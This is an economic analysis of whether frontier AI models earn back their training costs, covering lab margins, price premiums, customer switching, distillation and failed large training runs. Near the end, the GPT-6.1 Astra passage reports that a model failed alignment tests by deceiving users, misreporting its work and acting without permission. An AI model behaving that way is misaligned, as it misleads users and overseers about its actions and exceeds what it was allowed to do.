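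The weakest step in the GPT-5 calculation is the choice of which R&D to count. Amodei speaks of what a model costs to train, which could mean only the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If the share was the same in 2025, GPT-5's final run cost about $0.3 billion, and the model earned that back seven times over.

A lab can't do the final training run without the experiments that precede it, though, and revenue from customers has to cover the failed attempts too. Total R&D spending is therefore a better starting point than the cost of the final run. But the same research contributes to several models, so it is hard to say how much of the spending belongs to each. Sevilla and colleagues note that o1, an early reasoning model, probably contributed to GPT-5, so their $5 billion figure may be much too low. Some of the work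 on GPT-5 will also help later models such as GPT-6, which suggests that the figure is too high.

If carry-over means that some of GPT-5's cost is assigned to GPT-6, then some of the cost of earlier models must also be assigned to GPT-5. This lowers GPT-5's net cost only because the earlier research was cheaper. On the study's assumption that OpenAI's R&D spending was growing about 2.3-fold a year, the effect of any delay between research and revenue is easy to calculate. The table compares GPT-5's $2 billion of gross profit with different versions of its cost, in billions of dollars.

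| What GPT-5 has to earn back | Cost | Gross profit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run alone | 0.3 | about 7 |
| R&D at the level of a year earlier | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| R&D at the level of four months earlier | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| R&D from April to August 2025 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

If each generation's research served only the next generation, GPT-5 would have to earn back $3.8 billion, and it would still fall well short. It comes close to breaking even only if research takes, on average, a year longer to reach customers than the study assumes. Research that OpenAI paid for in the summer of 2025 would then mostly have served models that it sold in the autumn of 2026. That delay is plausible for some of the research but seems too long for most of it. A longer delay also makes financing harder, because the lab has to find the money a year earlier.

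GPT-5 therefore probably didn't earn back its cost before OpenAI replaced it, unless that cost includes little more than the final training run. The size of the shortfall is much less certain.

### What the 2026 accounts add

Anthropic's accounts lead to a different answer. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion of revenue and, by Downing's estimate, spent less than $3 billion on serving customers. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept a quarter of the sales they handled, as guessed earlier, their share was about $2 billion. That leaves a gross profit of about $11 billion, or nearly 70% of revenue, not far from the 75% Amodei used as a stylised figure in February.

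Anthropic's R&D compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025. Six months of gross profit would cover that and leave about $7 billion for a year of researchers' pay. That is ample, because Anthropic's entire staff, including people who do no research, cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $6.8 billion a year, when the company was much larger. Some of the research behind the models on sale in spring 2026 took place early that year, but subtracting Anthropic's full compute bill for the first quarter, $3.4 billion, would still leave about $3.5 billion for staff.

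So k was above 1 at Anthropic, and close to g. The company's total compute bill rose 1.8-fold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If R&D grew at about that rate, g was 1.8 for a six-month generation. Anthropic's operating loss over those six months was only $0.7 billion, so k can't have been much lower than g. Rijo gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and a loss of $567 million for the third, which means k rose slightly above g and then fell slightly below it.

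The claim probably wasn't true of Anthropic when Amodei first made it. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, which left $1.8 billion of gross profit at the 40% margin it projected that December. It had spent somewhere between $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion on compute in 2024, nearly all of it for research. Even the lower figure is well above that profit, and neither includes staff costs.

OpenAI's position seems to have changed little. If its 2026 revenue is about $40 billion and its gross margin is still around 30%, it will earn about $12 billion in gross profit, compared with the $15 billion it spent on R&D in 2025. That makes k about 0.8. The table above shows 0.9 for GPT-5, with a similar delay of about a year. At a 40% margin, k would be just above 1.

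Anthropic's better result comes from a short period of extraordinarily fast revenue growth. The investor-data site Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of about 23%. Compute spending rose by almost 80% in the third quarter, although part of that increase was due to the high price of short-term capacity. If revenue keeps growing more slowly than compute spending, Anthropic could return to steady losses even while its models earn back their costs, which is the situation Amodei described.

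### How long models last

Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, and thinks new models are the key to its growth. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, gives the same share for the third quarter and describes the company as in a race against churn, in which it must repeatedly renew its product and earn back its costs.

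A model with a short life can still earn back its cost. Eighty per cent of third-quarter revenue is about $13.6 billion, which at the first half's margin would leave more than $9 billion of gross profit in three months. That is about as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the preceding six months. Actual gross profit was probably lower because short-term compute was expensive. Still, these models were earning back their cost in months, while GPT-5 would have needed most of a year.

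The 80% figure also doesn't measure how long a model could go on earning. A lab that releases a new model every few months will get nearly all its revenue from recent models, even if customers would have been content with the old ones. When a customer moves from one Claude model to the next, the older model stops earning but Anthropic keeps the customer. If the customer switches to Google instead, Anthropic loses the revenue. A calculation for a single model treats the two cases alike.

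Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and OpenAI reportedly built GPT-5.2 in an emergency effort to answer its competitors. Patel suggested to Amodei that a lab that trained no new model would make a profit for about two months before its margins disappeared. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) is more optimistic and puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, at six to twelve months. None of these figures measures how long revenue lasts, but the range matters because a model that earned at GPT-5's rate would break even after ten months and recover only a fifth of its cost in two.

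A company can keep earning revenue from its models after they lose their lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models went through a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several versions of its Opus model and OpenAI's new Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half that quarter, though its growth had slowed. Customers have reasons to stay with a model that is no longer the best, and those reasons also affect how much extra the best model can earn.

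A new model can also reduce what the same customers pay. According to Nolan, the $600 million that Anthropic lost between the second and third quarters came partly from price cuts introduced with new model versions. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by use, as Kedrosky points out, so lower prices quickly affect its income. He expects the premium for the newest models to shrink sharply as rival models become more alike. If it does, k will fall even for a lab that keeps all its customers.

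### If every lab slowed down

Some defenders of the industry accept that a single lab may never recover its training costs, but argue that this can't be true of all labs together. They reason that a model is replaced quickly only because somebody trains a better one. If funding ran out and no lab could afford the next generation, the current models would stay at the frontier. Customers pay more than these models cost to run, so labs could keep selling them until they had recovered their development costs. After that, labs could fund improvements from profit, slowly enough for each model to earn back its cost.

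The arithmetic supports part of this argument. At the rate it was earning, GPT-5 needed about ten months to earn back its cost, and a general slowdown might well have given it that long. By the same reasoning, AI services would survive a collapse in investment. As long as a model brings in more than its inference costs, somebody will find it worthwhile to run, whether or not the people who paid for its training get their money back.

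But a lab can't slow the others down by slowing down itself. If OpenAI alone had kept GPT-5 as its flagship for ten months, its customers could have switched to Gemini 3 Pro for most of that time. A funding shortage wouldn't affect every lab equally either. Google and Meta could keep paying for training out of their advertising profits after lenders and shareholders had stopped supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs that most need their models to last longer would then be the first to fall behind.

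The argument also assumes that margins hold up while models stay the same. Patel objected to Amodei that a lab's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternative, so the lab has to keep making progress to keep its margin. If the best models stopped improving, weaker ones would catch up, including those that anyone can download and run. Dubach argues that the $10 billion model in Amodei's example may have only about six months before a free one performs comparably. A lab whose gross profit halved would need twenty months instead of ten to recover what GPT-5 cost, and it would never recover that money if competition drove prices down to the cost of inference.

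Amodei replied that AI is more likely to resemble cloud computing, where entry costs so much that only three or four companies compete and all make a moderate profit. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should protect margins further. This expectation is reasonable for the few labs that can afford to train the largest models, but it is less convincing as a defence against free models, because a company that offers one doesn't have to recover the cost of training it. Amodei conceded that if AI systems could build new models by themselves, the ability to make them might spread throughout the economy.

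A slowdown would also leave labs paying for compute they had ordered during the years of growth. A lab that stopped training larger models would have more chips than it needed and would have to pay for them out of revenue that new models no longer increased. In Amodei's example, spending falls as soon as the lab decides to train a smaller model, but a real lab would have to wait for its contracts to run out or find someone else to take the capacity.

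## The extra revenue that the best model earns

A lab whose model is better than its rivals' can charge more for it, or win more customers at the same price. This extra revenue or margin is called the frontier premium. It is a large part of the return on a bigger training run, and it shrinks as soon as another lab offers a model that is nearly as good.

### What the leading models cost

Labs charge businesses mostly by the token, a piece of text three to four characters long. Tokens that a model writes (output) cost more than tokens it reads (input), because a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write one token at a time. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) lists the prices on 17 July 2026 and calculates the cost of one attempt at a typical office task by an AI agent that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000.

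| Model | Company | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | One attempt, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.13 |
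| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.13 |

An attempt with Opus cost almost five times as much as one with Muse Spark and more than twice as much as one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Rolfes also counts as a frontier model. Opus and Sol, the main models of the two leading labs, cost nearly the same.

A similar price gap separated closed models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost about $1.74 and $3.48. At those prices, Rolfes's task costs 60 cents with Claude and 15 cents with DeepSeek.

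### Why a small lead can support a large price difference

Buyers want finished work, and a failed attempt usually costs them more than the tokens. Somebody has to notice the mistake and put it right. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs the buyer F, the average cost of a completed task is:

cost per completed task = (c + (1 − p) × F) / p

Rolfes sets F at $17, roughly the cost of ten minutes of an employee's time. He assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time, Gemini 88% and Muse Spark 75%. Under these assumptions, Muse Spark has the cheapest tokens but the highest cost per completed task, at $5.83, compared with $2.56 for Opus and $2.62 for Gemini.

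The same formula gives the most that Anthropic could charge for an attempt with Opus before a buyer would do better with the alternative.

| Cost of a failed attempt, $ | Highest price for Opus if the alternative is Gemini, $ | Highest price if the alternative is Muse Spark, $ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 3.55 |
| 100 | 2.54 | 20.15 |

When a failure costs $17, Opus's two extra percentage points of reliability justify a price two and a half times Gemini's. If Muse Spark were the only alternative, Anthropic could charge $3.55 for Opus. Because Gemini is also available, the limit is 66 cents, just above what Opus actually cost. The price of the next best model therefore matters more than the price of the cheapest one. If Gemini became as reliable as Opus, the limit would fall to 26 cents, no matter how far ahead of Muse Spark both models were.

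The premium also disappears when mistakes cost little. Rolfes puts the cost of a failure near zero for drafting and internal search, and at hundreds of dollars when a wrong answer reaches a customer or a regulator. On these figures, paying more for Opus than for Gemini is worthwhile only when a failure costs more than about $14.50.

Rolfes assumed the success rates rather than measuring them, and the comparison with Gemini depends entirely on a two-point difference between them. He also treats repeated attempts as independent, but a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again, so the formula underestimates the cost of unreliable models.

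### Higher margins and higher serving costs

Some of the price gap exists because bigger models cost more to run. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. At a serving cost of $7, Opus 4.8 would have a gross margin of 72%, close to the rough estimate of nearly 70% for Anthropic as a whole in the first half of 2026.

But Rolfes applies the same $7 cost to every model, which gives Luna and Grok a margin of −17% and Muse Spark −65%. This probably exaggerates their losses, because smaller models need less computation per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses about 50 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token. Independent companies sold access to it for $3.48 or less per million output tokens, and they had no obvious reason to sell at a loss.

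If Opus 4.7 cost $7 to serve and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost at most $3.48, then at least $3.50 of the $21.50 difference in output price came from higher serving costs, and up to $18 came from a higher margin. The $7 figure is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, and the split is sensitive to it. If Opus cost $15 to serve, a higher margin would account for at most $10 of the difference.

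Prices fell quickly later in the year. Ramp, a US company that handles card and bill payments for businesses, publishes data on its customers' AI spending. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) used these data to show that the effective price firms paid per token fell 41% between March and early September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found a further 21% drop in a single month in the autumn. Two public price indexes also fell, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), though no index covers all use.

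The labs cut their prices, although an average price can also fall because firms move to cheaper models. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices by roughly half, including reductions for GPT-6 and Opus 5.5. In July, Rolfes had said that a 15% cut in flagship prices by the end of August would mean a price war.

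Halving a $25 price would reduce the margin from 72% to 44% if serving still cost $7. But Rolfes thinks serving costs fall by a factor of two to three with each generation. If so, a lab could halve the price of a new model and keep its margin. Customers are therefore getting more for their money, but it is still unclear how the price cuts affect the labs' margins.

### How easily customers switch

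In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach (2026) argues that switching providers takes two lines of code, because nearly all of them accept requests in the same format. He makes an exception for models that customers have adapted to their own data, because they can't move those models elsewhere. His title refers to the small American steel mills that started with cheap reinforcing bars and then took one profitable product after another from the large producers. Rolfes thinks switching is harder, at least for customers who use a lab's agents inside their own systems, because the permissions, administrative tools and audit records take much longer to replace than the model.

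Ramp's billing data suggest that many firms don't need to drop one AI lab to use another. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the firms that buy AI. These firms can move work from one lab to the other without ending a contract, so the move would not change customer counts. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) says Ramp's customers readily change models depending on performance, price and restrictions on data.

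New suppliers can also gain customers fast. The share of Ramp's business customers paying SpaceX's AI division rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Anthropic's share also rose that month and OpenAI's was flat, so firms seem mostly to have added SpaceX without dropping their existing suppliers.

Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, even counting those who left. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures are comparable, the customers it had a year earlier account for roughly three-quarters of its revenue.

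These customers don't always choose the newest or most capable model. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Claude models, while Fable 5, which is more capable and more expensive, accounted for 8.0% (Ramp data, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). Firms also spent four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on its successor, Opus 4.7.

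A lead on general tests of ability can be worth very little. Digital Money Box's *OpenAI’s Miss, Anthropic’s Moment* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retook first place on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many such tests, on 23 April. It led Anthropic's Opus by three points. That quarter OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% and Anthropic's by 144%. Tech Brew attributes Anthropic's growth to the popularity of its programming tool, Claude Code, which suggests that customers cared more about programming than about the overall ranking.

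### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Mowshowitz and others linked the drop in Anthropic's quarterly growth, from 144% to 47%, to stronger rival models. OpenAI's results allow a rough test of this link. Tech Brew put OpenAI's revenue at about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put it at $10 billion in the third.

| 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
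| Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's revenue, $ billion | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Growth of the two together | – | 75% | 48% |
| Anthropic's share of the total | 45% | 63% | 63% |

Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI stopped rising over the quarter as a whole, though it didn't fall. That accounts for about two-thirds of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, and slower growth of the combined revenue accounts for the other third. The split is calculated in logarithms so that the two effects add up. It is approximate because OpenAI's figures are rounded and the companies count sales through cloud providers differently.

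OpenAI's recovery coincided with its release of new models in July, when its revenue from business customers rose 32%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. This supports the view that better competing models ended Anthropic's gains in market share.

Anthropic was still growing fast in July, however. Its run-rate revenue had risen from $47 billion in May to $65 billion. Growth then slowed in August and September to between 3.4% and 6.6% a month, as estimated by the financial blog ZeroHedge and reported by Wallstreetcn. Spending by Ramp's customers on all AI suppliers stalled at the same time. According to SnipVote, it grew 42% in July but only 1.5% over the next two months combined. If firms had just moved from Anthropic to OpenAI at similar prices, total spending would have kept growing.

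Falling prices explain some of this general slowdown. Anthropic lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts, too little to matter much, since its revenue would have grown by 52% without them. But the $600 million doesn't include the revenue lost when customers moved work to cheaper models, whether Anthropic's own or another company's.

Mowshowitz mentions two other possibilities. Anthropic's rules on retaining customer data made Fable, its most expensive widely sold model, unsuitable for some businesses, which may have held back sales. AI use may also dip in the summer. The seasonal explanation looks weak because OpenAI's growth accelerated in the same quarter and spending on Ramp rose only 1.65% in October, when people were back at work.

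The second quarter was also exceptional, so some slowdown was likely even without stronger competitors. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year, or 78% a quarter. Growth was far above that rate in the second quarter and well below it in the third, and averaged 89% over the two.

The evidence on what happened next conflicts. ZeroHedge's estimates imply a run-rate of $69 billion to $74 billion at the end of September, so Sacra's $80 billion for the end of October would mean growth of 8% to 16% in October. Kharazian found that Ramp's customers increased their token spending with Anthropic by just 0.5% that month. Ramp's panel consists of American businesses, so faster growth elsewhere could explain part of the difference.

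### How a model loses value when rivals improve

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, set out a theory in which a model loses economic value without getting any worse. They assume that a customer compares models using this formula:

V = θ ln K − p + ε

V is the customer's benefit from a model, K is the model's capability, p is its price, ε is the customer's personal preferences, and θ measures how much customers care about capability. A model with capability K₁ and a weaker one with capability K₂ are equally attractive on average when the better one costs θ ln(K₁/K₂) more, so that is the premium its developer can charge for the lead. Only the ratio of the two capabilities matters, so the premium stays the same if both models become twice as capable and falls to zero if the weaker one catches up.

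They then derive an approximate rate δ at which a model's economic value declines each year:

δ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × gap, where δ₁ = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N)

The first term is ordinary wear and upkeep. The second is the value a lab loses as the frontier advances at rate g, so even a leader loses value if it stops improving. This loss is larger when customers are sensitive to quality (a high θ) or when there are many competitors (N). The third term applies only to a lab that has fallen behind the leader, and it grows with the size of the gap.

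Zhang and Zhang set δ₀ at 8%, g at 10%, θ at 2.5 and N at 4. With these values, the model of a leader that stands still would lose value at a rate of about 37% a year, and half its value would be gone in a little under two years. They report a baseline of about 23% from their simulation, but that figure doesn't follow from their parameters. When one firm in the simulation raises its research investment by half, its rivals' annual loss rises above 40%, and the firm takes almost the whole market within five years.

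They chose these parameters to fit a general picture of the industry, and didn't estimate θ or the depreciation rate from customers' purchases. The rate of progress matters most. If a model's value halved in six to twelve months, as PitchBook estimates for a benchmark lead, the frontier would have to advance by 21% to 45% a year for the equation to hold, compared with the assumed 10%.

The theory also assumes that customers constantly reconsider their choice of supplier and can switch at no cost. Actual customers seem to switch more slowly. In the third quarter, Anthropic's relative quality slipped, by Mowshowitz's account, but its average share of the two labs' revenue held steady. The theory therefore explains why a premium disappears more convincingly than it explains how quickly that happens.

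### Fast followers and distillation

A fast follower waits for another lab to show what works and then reproduces it at lower cost. Dubach cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, in which the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in a ranking by user votes shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. He also compares Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3.00. The claim that a Qwen 3.5 model matches Sonnet comes from Alibaba's own tests and covers only selected benchmarks, so the two are probably less interchangeable than the price comparison implies.

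Businesses have begun to buy from such followers. Kharazian (2026) reports in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that DeepSeek appeared twice on Ramp's October list of fast-growing software suppliers, alongside services that make it easy to send work to cheaper models. Within a month, 1% of Ramp's customers had adopted Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe AI.

Competitors can follow quickly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. At $25 per million tokens, 100 billion output tokens cost $2.5 million, less than 1% of the roughly $300 million that GPT-5's final training run may have cost. The follower still needs a capable model to start from and its own computing for training. Distillation can shorten a lead but can't prevent one, because the follower has to wait until the stronger model is available.

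How much distillation matters depends on how fast followers would improve without it. If they rely heavily on distillation, a leading lab could prolong its premium by restricting access and detecting customers who collect outputs on a large scale. If they would soon reach the same level through their own experiments, published research and cheaper chips, these measures would gain the lab little time. Zhang and Zhang list distillation among the ways a lab loses exclusive control of a model, but their depreciation equation has no separate term for it. Falling prices don't show how much distillation matters either, because a capable, cheap model lowers prices whether or not its developer used distillation.

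Much of the pressure on Anthropic in 2026 came from companies that can afford very large training runs of their own. OpenAI's July models helped it grow as fast as Anthropic in the third quarter, and Kharazian expects SpaceX to become a third major competitor and push prices down. This competition would continue even if distillation stopped completely.

### Which customers pay the premium

The premium comes from a small group of customers. Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses on Ramp provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from the panel, and that many of these are venture-backed technology and finance companies. Their median spending in October was about $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

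These buyers still prefer expensive models. In October, 69.5% of spending went to Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the two labs' top models, up slightly from the month before. If these models cost five times as much per token as the other models, they would have handled only about 31% of the tokens.

Newer uses are less favourable to the best models. Customer service and support rose from 0.8% of assigned spending in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks this work will suit cheaper, faster models. Consumers mostly pay either nothing or a flat subscription of about $20 a month, and Rolfes doubts that they will pay for improvements they can't notice. More use can make up for a smaller premium, but so far it has done so only in part. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that token use on Ramp's panel grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold,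 so firms paid less than half as much per token as before.

In July 2026 the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost more than twice as much per task as Google's and about five times as much as the cheapest alternatives, and a good part of the difference was probably margin. A lab can charge this premium for perhaps six to twelve months before rivals catch up, mainly on programming and other work where mistakes are expensive. The premium goes to the few labs near the frontier more than to whichever one is narrowly ahead. A lab therefore has good reason to pay for the training that keeps it in that group. It can be much less sure that a more expensive model at the very top will sell, as Fable's small share of spending in July suggests.

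## Very large training runs that sold poorly

Labs pay for bigger training runs because they expect them to produce better models that bring in more revenue. Either expectation can be wrong. The extra computation may improve the model too little, or the better model may cost too much to run or reach customers after a rival has made it unnecessary. A lab may also decide that a finished model isn't safe to sell. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra are among the best-documented cases, and they failed for different reasons.

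### GPT-4.5

OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 under the name Orion and released it on 27 February 2025. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5 but never got the across-the-board improvement that name implied. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 largely because Altman had predicted a major advance.

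Seetharaman's Journal article, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), put the cost of each large Orion run at about half a billion dollars. OpenAI had done at least two by December 2024, and the gains did not justify the cost of operating the model. Epoch AI assumes that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, or 8% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

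GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard chat model at the time. But OpenAI already sold o3-mini, a small reasoning model, which means a model trained by trial and error to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
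| Science (GPQA) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |

Rivals did better at programming too. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites a coding test on which GPT-4.5 scored 45% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without step-by-step reasoning, scored 60%. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an even earlier and smaller Claude model.

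Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. At those rates, one attempt at Rolfes's typical office task would have cost $6.30, about ten times as much as with Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026. Despite the much higher price, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in only 57% to 63% of comparisons.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, uses earlier models to estimate how well GPT-4.5 should have performed given the computation used to train it. According to TBPN Digest's summary in *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), GPT-4.5 came close to the predicted trend, a little above in some areas and a little below in others, so the run wasn't necessarily a technical failure. But a larger model costs more each time someone uses it, so GPT-4.5 could improve as predicted and still be a bad purchase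 for most customers.

On 14 April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, which they use to build products on its models. It ended access on 14 July. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Techzine, said that the new GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance in important areas at a much lower cost. GPT-4.1's input price was $2, less than a thirtieth of GPT-4.5's. Paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5 until June 2026, when OpenAI retired it along with other models that had "limited usage".

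OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4.5 earned. At the company's 2024 gross margin of 40%, the model would have needed nearly $1 billion of revenue to recover the cost of its final training run alone. All of OpenAI's products together earned about that much in July 2025. GPT-4.5 almost certainly earned far less through the API. Its contribution to ChatGPT subscriptions can't be isolated, because subscribers could also use other models.

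The disappointment with GPT-4.5 led OpenAI to put more of its effort into reasoning training, which offered gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text) for much less computation. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run following the old pattern of hundredfold increases would have needed at least 200,000. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI did not shrink its research budget. Its total R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

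### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, and released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, at the same time. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) gives Behemoth's size as nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for each token. Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests. Because Meta let anyone download its Llama models, Behemoth is a better test of whether a bigger run improves quality than of whether it raises revenue.

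Meta postponed the release of its Behemoth model to June, then to autumn or later, and never released it. Engineers struggled to improve the model enough, according to the Wall Street Journal report relayed by Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. In July, members of the company's new superintelligence lab discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* cites New York Times sources who said that Meta had finished training Behemoth but stopped testing it when the new lab was set up.

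The final run seems to have been fairly cheap. Meta used 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion operations a second. A commenter on *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimates that the run took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take those chips about 46 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $70 million, less than a fifth of the central estimate for GPT-4.5. This excludes the cost of experiments, restarts and staff.

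*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) blames several technical choices. To save computation, Meta divided long texts into blocks, and in most of the model's layers a token at the start of a block had no access to what came before. This makes long chains of reasoning difficult. Partway through the run, Meta also changed how the model assigned tokens to its specialised parts, and switched to web data from its own crawler, which the team struggled to clean. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the tests to catch the first problem and a leader to choose between competing research directions. If they are right, a larger run with the same design would have wasted more money.

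Meta responded by spending much more. It paid over $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. The price was about 200 times the estimated cost of Behemoth's final run. Even the typical offer to a researcher joining the new team, $200 million over four years, was more than the run cost. Meta was also building a one-gigawatt training cluster in Ohio and putting some of its chips in tent-like structures to get them working sooner.

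By December 2025, Meta was working on a paid model code-named Avocado, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025). Meta's advertising profits made this response possible.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

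Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system does what people intend. *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools even when that was risky. These faults matter most when a model works unsupervised, and the ability to do so was this model's main selling point.

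OpenAI has not said what GPT-6.1 cost. The loss may have been much smaller than the cost of a full training run, because a model numbered 6.1 may have reused most of the work that went into GPT-6. OpenAI also gave up any additional sales the model would have brought in. Its revenue was roughly $10 billion in the third quarter, so if GPT-6.1 had raised revenue by 5%, OpenAI would have lost about $170 million in sales for each month without it. OpenAI limited the delay by releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

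### Four causes of commercial failure

| Model | Gain in quality | Cost of serving | Timing | Release standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | On trend, but weak in mathematics and coding | Very high | Cheaper reasoning models already on sale | Passed |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Too small | Never tested commercially | Rivals moved ahead during delays | No reported problem |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reportedly large | Unknown | Due soon after GPT-6 | Failed alignment tests |

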